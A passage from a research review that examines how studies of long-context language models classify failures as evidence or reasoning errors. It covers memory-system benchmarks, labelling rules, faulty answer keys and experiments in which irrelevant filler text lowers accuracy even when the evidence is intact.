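| Ding and colleagues | Algorithms worked through by hand | QwQ | Not given | GPT-5, overlapping labels | 71.1% retrieval, 89.2% backtracking |
| *LongDS-Bench* | Data analysis | Five models | 3,207 | An AI agent, one main label | More errors in tracking the state of the analysis than in recalling its history |

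In the memory systems, an evidence error usually means that external retrieval failed. Guan and colleagues, who found fairly even counts of the two errors on LongBench v2, gave the model the text itself, so the model had to find the evidence. A low rate of evidence errors in a memory system is therefore weak evidence that a model can find a clause in 100,000 tokens of text.

### Overlapping labels

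One problem Ding and colleagues studied closely was finding two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The model can subtract each number from the target and check whether the result has already appeared. In one case, QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, read 31,753 at position 156. At position 382, it correctly worked out that it needed 31,753, but then wrote that the number was not in the list. About 98% of the equations in its reasoning on this problem were correct, so arithmetic was not the main difficulty.

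For the wider count, Ding and colleagues used GPT-5 to check QwQ's reasoning for two kinds of failure wherever the final answer was wrong. A retrieval failure meant QwQ forgot something from earlier in its reasoning or misread the input. A backtracking failure meant it explored too few alternatives or kept rechecking the same steps. An answer could have both labels, and at least 60.3% of the wrong answers did, since the two percentages add up to 160.3%.

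Suppose every wrong answer had at least one label. Then exactly 60.3% had both, 10.8% had only a retrieval failure and 28.9% had only a backtracking failure. If the rules had allowed one label per answer, the result would have depended on what happened to the 60.3%:

| Label given when both apply | Retrieval | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 71.1% | 28.9% |
| Backtracking | 10.8% | 89.2% |

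Either kind of failure could have come out as the main one, with no change in QwQ's answers.

The labels also don't establish what caused a wrong answer. QwQ's reasoning was much longer when it failed, which left more room for slips that may not have mattered. Comparing failed attempts with successful ones helps, and Ding and colleagues did this for a related behaviour on the easiest problems. QwQ went back and forth between wrong results 1.03 times per failed attempt and 0.2 times per successful one. The behaviour is clearly associated with failure, though some of the difference may come from the greater length of failed attempts.

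Many of these retrieval failures would count as reasoning errors in a study of long documents, because QwQ lost track of its own intermediate results. The inputs were short, with a median of 2,702 tokens even at the hardest level and none over 32,000.

### Which stage gets the label

A system with several stages can lose evidence after finding it. In *LazyMem*, a search returns up to 50 messages, and a small 4-billion-parameter model compresses them, along with neighbouring messages, into a short summary. Qwen3-32B then answers from the summary. On LongMemEval, 13 of the 15 failures occurred because the small model dropped or distorted evidence that the search had found. Many of these failures were on questions that draw on several conversations, where the small model kept the right messages but left out details that seemed minor in each one.

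Whether these failures count as evidence errors depends on whether a study examines what the search found or what the answering model received. The search had found the passages in all 15 failures, so a study of the search would report no evidence errors. The answering model didn't receive the necessary details in 13 of them, so a study of that model would report 13 evidence errors (87%). On LoCoMo, evidence errors make up 40% of failures by the first measure and 60% by the second.

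This may explain much of the contrast with MERA, which had 27 reasoning errors among 31 failures on LongMemEval. MERA also rewrites conversations, breaking each message into short facts that the answering model receives instead of the original wording. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* counts a wrong answer as a reasoning error if the system had recovered the evidence. If MERA found the right message but had already lost a detail while turning it into facts, the failure could be counted as a reasoning error.

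Data analysis raises a similar problem because later steps build on earlier ones. If an agent applies the wrong filter at request 5 and ten later requests depend on the result, this one mistake can produce eleven failures, because *LongDS-Bench* grades each request separately. The ten later ones are "cascade errors", in which the agent handles the current request correctly but starts from a wrong earlier result. Cascade errors are the largest category in the benchmark, but a count of original mistakes would leave them out.

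The benchmark groups cascade errors with two other types as "long-horizon errors", which make up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. In a state error, the agent uses the wrong version of the analysis. For example, a user changes the definition of an active customer and later asks for a result under the original definition, but the agent applies the new one. In a memory error, the agent fails to recall or use something from the history. State errors are more common than memory errors, but the two are hard to tell apart, since an agent may use the new definition because it has forgotten the old one.

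People checked the AI agent's labels in two ways. In one sample of 200 failures, they chose labels without seeing the agent's, and agreed with it 81.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.75). In another sample of 200, they saw the agent's label and the reasons for it, and accepted the label 89% of the time (a kappa of 0.87). Agreement was higher in the second sample even though it deliberately included borderline cases, probably because people tend to go along with a plausible label, so the figure from blind labelling is more trustworthy.

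### How much evidence counts as found

*LongMemEval-V2* classifies errors more finely than as evidence or reasoning errors. Its questions are about customised websites, and the evidence is in records of an agent's earlier work on them. A memory system selects material from the records, and a separate model, the reader, answers from it. An error is a major retrieval miss if the system returned nothing from the right group of tasks, a minor retrieval miss if it returned only wrong records from the right group, and a reading error if it returned the right record but the reader answered wrongly. A wrong answer also counts as a reading error if the system returned the correct answer's text or web address. Questions about the website's pitfalls and questions that rest on a false assumption have their own categories.

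The distinction between major and minor misses helps developers decide what to fix. A system with many minor misses searches in roughly the right place and may only need to rank records better, while many major misses suggest that its queries are wrong.

Some errors counted as reading errors are probably cases of missing evidence. A record has 28 steps on average, and the system may return a few steps that don't show the answer. Some questions also need several records, but the evidence counts as found if the system returns just one.

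The developers' own tests support this. Qwen3.5-9B answered 59.6% of the questions correctly when it received the full records, which contained the answers, and 82.5% when it received only the relevant steps and some notes on the tasks. All its failures with the full records would count as reading errors, yet 57% of them disappeared when the developers selected the right steps. Some of the full records were too long for the context window, so part of the gain may come from restoring text the model had not received.

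The standard matters more when a question requires more passages. Suppose a question needs three passages, and a search has an 80% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), but the chance of finding all three is only 51.2% (0.8³). A labeller who accepts any one passage would report missing evidence in fewer than 1% of cases, while a labeller who requires all three would report it in about 49%. In the lease example, if a model had both original clauses but not the amendment, the first labeller would classify its mistake as a reasoning error and the second would classify it as an evidence error.

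Both LongMemEval and LoCoMo include some questions that the conversations don't answer, and the correct response is to say so. *Chain-of-Memory* counts invented answers to these questions as reasoning failures. They account for about 8 of its 88 reasoning failures, so leaving them out would only lower the share of all errors that are reasoning failures from 74.6% to 73%.

Unanswerable questions may matter more on LoCoMo, which has 446 of them. MERA was tested on these questions and did worse on them than on any other type. *Chain-of-Memory* and *LazyMem* left them out. Because these questions have no supporting evidence for a search to miss, including them probably raises MERA's share of reasoning errors.

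### Better retrieval, more reasoning errors

Even if all researchers used the same rules, the share of reasoning errors would depend on how often the model had the evidence. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* expresses this with an approximation:

P(correct) ≈ P(evidence sufficient) × P(correct given sufficient evidence)

Call the two probabilities on the right s and r. A model without sufficient evidence makes an evidence error, which happens in a share 1 − s of all cases. A model with sufficient evidence fails in a share 1 − r of those cases, so reasoning errors make up s(1 − r) of the total. Their share of all failures is

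s(1 − r) / (1 − sr)

Suppose a model always answers correctly 80% of the time when it has the evidence, and only the search improves.

| Evidence sufficient (s) | Correct answers | Evidence errors | Reasoning errors | Reasoning share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 40% | 12% | 23% |
| 80% | 64% | 20% | 16% | 44% |
| 95% | 76% | 5% | 19% | 79% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 1% | 19.8% | 95% |

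The model reasons equally well in every row, but the share of its errors that are reasoning errors rises from 23% to 95%. The number of reasoning errors rises too, because better search gives the model more chances to make them. A developer who looked only at the last column might conclude that better search had damaged the model's reasoning.

MERA's results fit this pattern. A LoCoMo question has three to four relevant messages on average, compared with about 1.5 for LongMemEval. MERA's search found 80.5% of the relevant messages on LoCoMo and 98.9% on LongMemEval, so few failures on LongMemEval could come from missing evidence.

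Dividing the number of correct answers by the total of correct answers and reasoning errors gives a rough estimate of r. This assumes that the system had the evidence whenever it answered correctly. On LongMemEval, MERA's developers used 101 questions, so 31 failures leave 70 correct answers, and r is about 70/(70 + 27), or 72%. On LoCoMo, 655 failures leave 1,331 correct answers, and r is about 1,331/(1,331 + 416), or 76%. The system used the evidence about equally well on both datasets. The shares of reasoning errors, 87% and 64%, differ mainly because evidence was missing more often on LoCoMo.

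The LoCoMo count of 655 failures corresponds to 67.0% accuracy, which matches MERA's result with GPT-4o-mini rather than its best result, 77.4% with Qwen3-30B. The better run would have had only about 449 failures, possibly with a different mix of errors.

For *Chain-of-Memory*, the same calculation can be checked against an oracle test. The system answered 382 of 500 questions correctly with Qwen3-32B and made 88 reasoning errors, so r is 382/470, or 81.3%. *Chain-of-Memory* also reports that the same model scored 81.8% when given only the annotated evidence. The close match suggests that the labels are about right in total, although individual labels could still be wrong.

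The estimates of r are easier to compare than the shares because they don't depend directly on the quality of the search, though they do depend on the answering model and its settings. *Chain-of-Memory* turned off Qwen3-32B's extended reasoning, and the model made 17.6 reasoning errors per 100 questions on LongMemEval. In *LazyMem*, the same model reasoned at length and made 2 per 100. Extended reasoning probably helped, but the *LazyMem* figure is also lower because the experts labelled only the first stage that failed.

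### How much 31 failures can show

When a study examines few failures, chance alone can considerably change the share of each error type. For 27 reasoning errors in 31 failures, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of 71% to 95% for their share.

| Study | Reasoning errors | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERA, LongMemEval | 27 of 31 | 87% | 71–95% |
| *Chain-of-Memory*, LongMemEval | 88 of 118 | 75% | 66–82% |
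| MERA, LoCoMo | 416 of 655 | 64% | 60–67% |
| *LazyMem*, LongMemEval | 2 of 15 | 13% | 4–38% |

Chance could easily explain the gap between MERA and *Chain-of-Memory* on LongMemEval. The gap between MERA and *LazyMem* is too large for that, even with only 15 failures in *LazyMem*, and is more likely due to differences in the systems and the labelling rules.

These intervals account only for chance in which failures were sampled and assume that every label is correct. If a second labeller moved three of MERA's 27 reasoning errors to another category, the share of reasoning errors would fall from 87% to 77%. The paper describes its percentages as diagnostic evidence, not exact causal rates.

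### Faulty answer keys and judging mistakes

Some failures in these counts are correct answers marked wrong because of a faulty key or a mistake by the automatic judge. *LazyMem*'s experts excluded such cases, and the published scores show roughly how many. On LoCoMo, the system with the small compression model scored 0.68 on 314 questions, so the judge marked about 100 answers wrong. The experts kept 60 of these as real errors, which implies they excluded about 40. With a larger compression model, the judge marked about 97 answers wrong and the experts kept 62. On LongMemEval, they kept all 15 failures of one version and all 7 of the other. The problem therefore seems to be mostly LoCoMo's answer key, or how the judge applied it.

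If 40% of MERA's 655 failures on LoCoMo were also faulty, about 260 of them would not be the system's errors. That is more than the 178 failures that MERA's developers attributed to retrieval. This is only an illustration, because the developers used more of the questions and may have used a stricter or more lenient judge.

Faulty keys matter more as models improve, because the number of faulty keys stays the same while the number of real errors falls. If a share e of the keys is wrong and a model's measured accuracy is A, faulty keys can account for at most this share of its failures:

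e / (1 − A)

If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, which is the developers' estimate for LongBench v2, faulty keys can explain at most 3/40, or about 8%, of the failures of a model that scores 60%. The limit is 3/10, or 30%, for a model that scores 90%, and at 97% faulty keys could explain every failure. The true share will often be lower, since a model can also choose the same wrong answer as the key.

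Most failures caused by a wrong answer key are counted as reasoning errors, because the model has usually found the right passage. Suppose a model is marked wrong on 10 questions, 4 because it missed evidence, 3 because it reasoned badly and 3 because the key was wrong. A labeller who trusts the key would count 6 reasoning errors in 10 failures, or 60%. Excluding the questions with wrong keys leaves 3 reasoning errors in 7 failures, or 43%.

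A judge that rejects correct answers has the same effect. In *LongDS-Bench*, the judge disagreed with people on 6.9% of the answers they checked, so it may have wrongly rejected some answers and wrongly accepted others. *Chain-of-Memory* used GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B both to answer the questions and to judge the answers. These models may have misread some correct answers, or accepted mistakes that they would have made themselves.

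Mistakes in the list of evidence have the opposite effect. If an annotator overlooked a second passage containing the answer, a model that found this passage but reasoned badly would appear to have missed the evidence. To prevent this, *LongMemEval-V2* searched its records again for every place where an answer appeared. An AI agent proposed additional records, and people checked those that went into the benchmark.

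Correcting a published benchmark can change its error analysis as well as its scores. MMLongBench-Doc-V2 has a corrected answer key, so researchers who labelled failures on the original edition would have to check whether the model answers they labelled were actually wrong. Labellers could do much of this checking as they work, flagging doubtful answers in the key, because they already have to read the question, the evidence and the model's reasoning.

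## Can length or position cause errors when the evidence is available?

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that language models answered questions well when the relevant document was near the beginning or end of the context, and less well when it was in the middle. Researchers still call this result "lost in the middle", after their paper's title. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes it as a clear U shape in accuracy.

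The position of the answer now has little effect on large models in simple lookups. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document in each of five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. With 500 questions at each position, chance could produce gaps of two or three points. DeepSeek-V4's gap was larger in Arabic, at 6.2 points.

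In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, most models did best at restoring a missing sentence when it belonged in the middle of the document. Its developers suspect that the models were following surface cues such as repeated words.

A model that overlooks a document in the middle of its context makes an evidence error. Length and position are a bigger problem for error analysis if they also cause mistakes after the model has found all the evidence it needs. Those mistakes would count as reasoning errors even though the model could do the same reasoning in a shorter text.

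### Perfect recitation, worse answers

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025), Yufeng Du and colleagues split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. One example sets x1 to 100, x2 equal to x1 and x3 to x2 + 46, and asks for x3. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, a model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, but then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

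The experiments used four kinds of problem:

- Variable sums: the evidence gives the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three.
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems: the evidence is the story with some worked steps.
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects: the evidence is the problem description, and the options come after the filler.
- HumanEval, a set of programming problems: the evidence describes the function that the model has to write.

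Du and colleagues deliberately made retrieval easy. They put the evidence in one piece at the start of the context and used Paul Graham's essays as filler. To measure retrieval, they asked models to copy the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

With 30,000 tokens of essays added as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, the same number as without filler. But its accuracy on these problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, or from 51% to 19% after correcting for guessing among four options.

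The other tasks showed similar gaps between recitation and accuracy. On variable sums, Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, while its rate of perfect recitation fell from 100% to 83%. Mistral 7B recited the programming problems more reliably with 30,000 tokens of filler than without (91% against 81.5%), but the share it solved fell from 34.8% to zero.

### Blank and hidden filler

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In another test, they put the spaces before the evidence, so the evidence was next to the question.

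Finally, they masked the filler. A language model processes each token by giving weights to the tokens before it, a mechanism called attention. Masking sets the filler's weights to zero, so the model receives no information from it. But every token keeps its position number, so the question is still thousands of positions away from the evidence.

The table shows how many percentage points Llama 3.1 8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

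| | Score without filler | Essays | Spaces | Spaces before the evidence | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96–97% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

Putting the evidence next to the question helped a lot with variable sums and programming, so distance accounts for part of the loss on those tasks. On MMLU, the loss was about 20 points in every version. The researchers concluded that input length alone hurts performance, even without distraction or retrieval failure.

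But models may do badly on long runs of spaces and masked tokens because such inputs are unusual. In November 2026, Yinuo Liu's *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* repeated the masking test and again found losses on MMLU, this time of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a four-digit code in 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, such as random words. It succeeded 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was visible but only 48% to 54% when the same filler was masked. Liu's explanation is that masking leaves long gaps between positions, and models never encounter such gaps in training.

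Blank spaces can also lower scores. In the same paper, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral filler and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of spaces. In *VeriWorld* (2026), a benchmark of spatial tasks in 3D environments, adding 750 words of repetitive filler cut a newer model's successes on one task from 20 out of 20 to 7. Ordinary prose of the same length had no effect on that model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and eight other models hardly changed with either filler.

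The losses with essays are therefore more relevant to real documents than those with spaces or masks, but essays can also distract the model, so these losses can't be attributed to length alone. Neither paper establishes whether length alone harms reasoning. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* tested visible neutral filler on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens, and its retrieval tests covered only small models.

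### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues also tested recitation and solving in separate runs. A model that can copy the evidence when told to may still overlook part of it when asked only for an answer. On MMLU, models were instructed to give only the number of the correct option, so there was no written reasoning to check.

*RecaLLM* (2026) tested models on looking up a value in a long context, either directly or after solving a mathematics problem that determined which value to look up. The models were much less accurate at the lookup after reasoning, although they still solved the mathematics problems well. Some apparent reasoning errors on MMLU could therefore be retrieval failures that the recitation run did not reveal.

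Du and colleagues then tried to prevent the failures by having the model first recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recited text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on RULER questions about documents.

The procedure works like an oracle test in which the model selects its own evidence, and the gain is just as hard to interpret. Part of the gain is unrelated to text length, because the procedure raised Mistral's accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% even without filler.

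Another limitation is that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were small and already dated when the paper appeared. Larger models held up better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 point on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU but gained 6.2 on GSM8K, and both models stayed at 100% on variable sums.

Claude was the exception. Its MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so many of its responses were probably not valid answer choices. The researchers did not measure recitation for the closed models, partly because these models sometimes refused to recite, so it is unknown whether their retrieval was intact, even where the losses were large.

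### Less checking after a long text

Newer reasoning models can also do worse after irrelevant text, even when they don't need to find anything in it. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad mathematics problems. The prompt labelled the plays as old data and gave the complete problem at the end.

All five models wrote less reasoning than when they received the problem alone. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, average reasoning length fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. The other four models' accuracy fell by between 2.5 and 6.7 percentage points, though the smallest drop, Gemini 3 Flash's, could be due to chance.

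Much of the missing reasoning was checking. On a set of easier problems, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer, but wrote 36% less after that point. Rodionov and colleagues then removed the last 64 tokens from almost finished reasoning and let the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning 21% of the time without filler and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the context. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote "wait" less than half as often. The earlier reasoning was identical in both cases, so the filler must have caused the difference.

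The researchers also made models continue by adding a sentence telling them to check everything again. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the context, and to 71.8% when the researchers removed the plays before the check. The latter was close to its score of 72.7% on the problems alone. The check helped Qwen3.5-27B much less.

Shorter reasoning does not explain the whole loss. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on problems with irrelevant text until it wrote almost as much reasoning with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text as without it. The model still scored lower with the irrelevant text (93.8%) than without it (96.1%).

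These are good candidates for reasoning errors caused by the context. The problem was complete and in the easiest position, and when Qwen3-32B mentioned the plays at all, it dismissed them as irrelevant. But just a few hundred tokens of filler were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer filler shortened it by about half.

### A stable average can hide changed answers

Irrelevant text can change a model's accuracy on individual questions even when its average score barely changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, rising on some and falling on others.

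To separate these changes from ordinary variation, the researchers ran each question 20 times without filler and 20 times with it, and estimated how much the results would differ by chance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4 lost 26.2 points on the tenth of questions where its score fell most, after the researchers subtracted the chance effect. GPT-5.5 lost 10.0 points on its own worst tenth, although its average rose by 0.3. The affected questions differed between models.

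Length was only part of the cause here too. Ten tokens of invented words were enough to change some answers, and GPT-5.5's losses on its worst questions stopped growing at 100 tokens. Both models ran without extended reasoning in the main test. Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, but its performance still dropped sharply on some questions.

On the MMLU-Pro questions where GPT-5.4 did much worse with filler made of invented words, 62% of the new errors were mistakes in calculation. A labeller would call these reasoning errors, since the question was in the context and the arithmetic was wrong. But the model often got the same arithmetic right without the filler.

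### A problem among other problems

Zhang and colleagues, who audited developers' long-context results, also ran their own experiment in May 2026, the Context Rot Evaluation. It varies position, filler and length together. Each prompt contains a GSM8K problem, either in the middle or at the end of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The whole problem moves, so the evidence always stays next to the question.

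There are three kinds of filler: other GSM8K problems with worked solutions, GSM8K problems without solutions, and neutral prose from Wikipedia and the news. Nine models each attempted 50 problems in every condition they were tested in. The table shows their accuracy at 64,000 tokens, first with the problem at the end and then with it in the middle. The last four models in the table are newer releases and were not tested with neutral prose.

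| | Worked solutions | Questions only | Neutral prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% → 0% | 92% → 4% | 90% → 58% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 4% | 98% → 100% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% → 56% | 82% → 34% | 86% → 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% → 98% | 98% → 76% | 98% → 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98% → 92% | 96% → 60% | 98% → 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 84% → 30% | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 50% | – |
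| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 82% | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 64% | – |

MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points when the problem moved to the middle of worked solutions, but it solved all 50 problems in the middle of neutral prose, so neither length nor position was enough to make it fail. Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly did worse when the problem was in the middle of neutral prose.

When the filler was worked solutions, three of the four newer models stayed within 4 points of their end score, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points, far fewer than its predecessor. But when the filler was unanswered questions, all four did worse in the middle at every length. At 64,000 tokens, they lost between 18 and 54 points.

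The filler may help explain these losses. A model can pick out the target among worked solutions because it is the only problem without an answer, but among unanswered questions only an instruction in the prompt, if there is one, identifies the target. The less clear the prompt is about which question to answer, the less these losses show about the effect of position. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions might describe the failures better than sensitivity to position.

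Their smaller test with ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, supports this interpretation. Filler made of unanswered questions lowered the accuracy of three models by 28 to 46 points even when the target was at the end, the supposedly safe position.

With 50 problems per condition, the 95% margin of error is as wide as ±14 points, so the small differences in the table could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76% when the problem was in the middle of unanswered questions, but 90% in a second run with a different random seed. The largest losses far exceed this margin.

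### Repeating the problem at the end

Zhang and colleagues next left the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, all nine models scored within 4 points of their normal score with the problem at the end. MiMo-v2-Flash, for example, rose from 22% to 98% among unanswered questions. The models could evidently solve the problems with all the filler present, so neither lack of ability nor the amount of text explains the failures.

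Repeating the problem at the end can't show why a model failed on the copy in the middle, because the model can ignore that copy and solve the one at the end. The second copy also makes it clear which problem to solve. When the researchers put both copies in the middle instead, Kimi K2.5's accuracy rose from 40% to 92%, while Qwen2.5-7B's stayed at 4%. The problem was no nearer the end, but repetition may have helped Kimi K2.5 recognise the target, since no other problem appeared twice.

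At 64,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end helped less reliably. When the surrounding text consisted of worked solutions, the repetition brought MiMo-v2-Flash back to 96%, but Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4.7-FlashX remained 10 and 12 points below their scores with the problem only at the end. With 50 problems, differences of that size could be due to chance, but the longer text may have lowered the scores somewhat.

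### Correct answers to the wrong problem

Zhang and colleagues checked whether each wrong number from the first five models was the correct answer to one of the filler problems. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the errors matched a filler answer, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because many school problems have small whole numbers as answers.

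A rough correction for coincidence is possible. Suppose that a share f of the errors in the middle came from answering another problem, and that 22% of the remaining errors matched by chance. Then

f + 0.22 × (1 − f) = 0.76

which gives f ≈ 0.69. By this estimate, about two thirds of the errors in the middle were answers to the wrong problem. The figure is only approximate, because models made few errors at the end, and a longer prompt contains more filler answers that could match by chance.

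The type of filler helps show whether a model copied a wrong answer or got it by solving the wrong problem. With 8,000 tokens of worked solutions as filler and the target problem in the middle, all of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers matched the answer to the last filler problem, which it could have copied from the text. With 32,000 tokens of unanswered questions as filler, 89% of its wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, but only 3% matched the answer to the last one. These answers were not in the text, so the model had probably solved a filler problem instead of the target.

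Such an error does not fit neatly into either main category. A model that correctly solves a neighbouring problem has failed to use the passage it needed, which is an evidence error. Yet the model may have read the target and misjudged which problem to answer. A labeller who knows only that the target was in the context might record a reasoning error, even if every step of the reasoning was correct or the model did no reasoning and copied the answer from a worked solution.

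A separate label for answering the wrong problem would avoid this. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used one in their analysis of GPT-5.4, where it covered 6% of the new errors on MMLU-Pro and 19% of those on Humanity's Last Exam. Such errors would probably be rarer on LongBench v2, where each item has one question about the text. The nearest equivalent there is a correct calculation based on a decoy, a passage that resembles the evidence.

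### Reasoning errors that disappear in a shorter text

Llama 3.1 8B could recite 97% of the MMLU problems, so a labeller who relied on recitation would call nearly all of its failures reasoning errors. It answered 61.0% of the questions wrongly with the essays and 36.8% without them. Removing the essays therefore cut its failures by 40% (24.2/61.0). The table gives the same calculation for several newer models. In every case, the model had the complete problem and the extra text was irrelevant.

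| Model and task | Irrelevant text | Wrong with it | Wrong without it | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 30,000 tokens of essays | 61.0% | 36.8% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b, olympiad problems | 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 36.0% | 26.2% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad problems | 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 32.2% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, olympiad problems | 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 19.7% | 17.2% | 13% |
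| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 10,000 tokens of invented words | 20.9% | 18.8% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 10,000 tokens of invented words | 19.5% | 19.8% | None |

The table can't be used to rank the models because the tasks and fillers differ. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The shares are net figures, so some of GPT-5.5's individual failures would still disappear without the invented words.

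A label of "reasoning error" doesn't show whether the model would make the same mistake on a single page. If the mistake persists with a short text, the model needs to reason better about that kind of problem, but if it disappears, a shorter context or a separate recitation step may be enough. The reasoning errors that Guan and colleagues reported on LongBench v2 came from inputs of up to 120,000 tokens, and an unknown share of them may disappear with a shorter text.

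An error analysis could estimate what share of apparent reasoning errors come from the extra text by rerunning each one in two ways, first with the evidence alone and then with the evidence inside ordinary, unrelated prose of the original length. If the model succeeds with the evidence alone but fails again in the prose, the extra text is the likely cause. If it succeeds in both, the distractors in the original document are more likely the cause. Both versions and the original text need several attempts each, as in any rerun of failed questions.

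## Where does finding end and reasoning begin?

Sorting failures into evidence errors and reasoning errors assumes that a model first finds the evidence and then reasons from it. The output format that Guan and colleagues used imposes this order by putting quotes before reasoning. An oracle test also depends on this order, since the tester finds the evidence and leaves the reasoning to the model.

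The assumption suits questions like the one about the lease, where one person could mark the two clauses and the amendment, and another could work out the date from them. But for some questions, nobody can mark the evidence without solving part of the problem, and for others the evidence is the whole text. The label then depends on where the labeller chooses to separate finding from reasoning.

### Recognising evidence by inference

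*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) removes the word matching that makes ordinary needle tests easy. In one item, the needle places a character called Yuki next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. In a harder version, the question is who has been to Saxony, the German state that includes Dresden.

To find Yuki, a model must connect the opera house with the city where it stands. It could think of Dresden's landmarks first and look for them in the text, or it could consider whether each sentence implies a visit to Dresden. Either way, it has to do some of the inference before it finds Yuki.

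Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models with claimed context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on texts of under 1,000 tokens and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Eleven of the 13 models scored less than half as high at 32,000 tokens as on the short texts.

If the short texts serve as a rough oracle test, 98% of GPT-4o's failures disappear ((99.3 − 69.7)/(100 − 69.7)), and nearly all of them would count as retrieval failures. But the models did much better on long texts when the question shared words with the needle. They could find a sentence about the opera house if the question mentioned it. In the long text, they more often failed to connect that sentence with Dresden, which most people would call a failure of inference.

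These models are now old, but small open models still do badly. In November 2026, *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reported that Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. The low score at 4,000 tokens suggests that the model has problems besides length. It may not know some of the facts that link the needles to the questions.

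### Finding as a computation

A list of random strings has no meaning to infer, but finding something in it can still take a lot of work. Jain and Velingker's benchmark, PredicateLongBench (July 2026), includes a task with about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, or 128,000 tokens. The model must find the only five consecutive strings that are in alphabetical order. An invented list of three-letter strings shows the idea:

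wex bim gax lud pev tor cas zun dak fip rov moz wub hel

The answer is "bim gax lud pev tor". The list also contains a near-match, "dak fip rov moz wub", which would be in order if "rov" and "moz" changed places.

A short program could solve the task in one pass. It would compare each string with the one before it, add one to a counter if the two were in order, reset the counter to one if they weren't, and stop when the counter reached five. Finding the run gives the answer, so no reasoning remains.

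A reasoning error is therefore almost impossible on this task, because a model would have to locate the right run and then copy it wrongly. Jain and Velingker checked for this and found that no model's wrong answers had the first word correct. A labeller would have to call all these answers evidence errors, even if the mistake was in comparing two strings, which is a small piece of reasoning.

The researchers also planted eight near-matches, either scattered through the list or clustered around the correct run. They repeated the test with the words of real documents from LongBench v2, where the sorted run was 6 to 10 words long. The table shows accuracy with high reasoning effort and a limit of about 16,000 output tokens.

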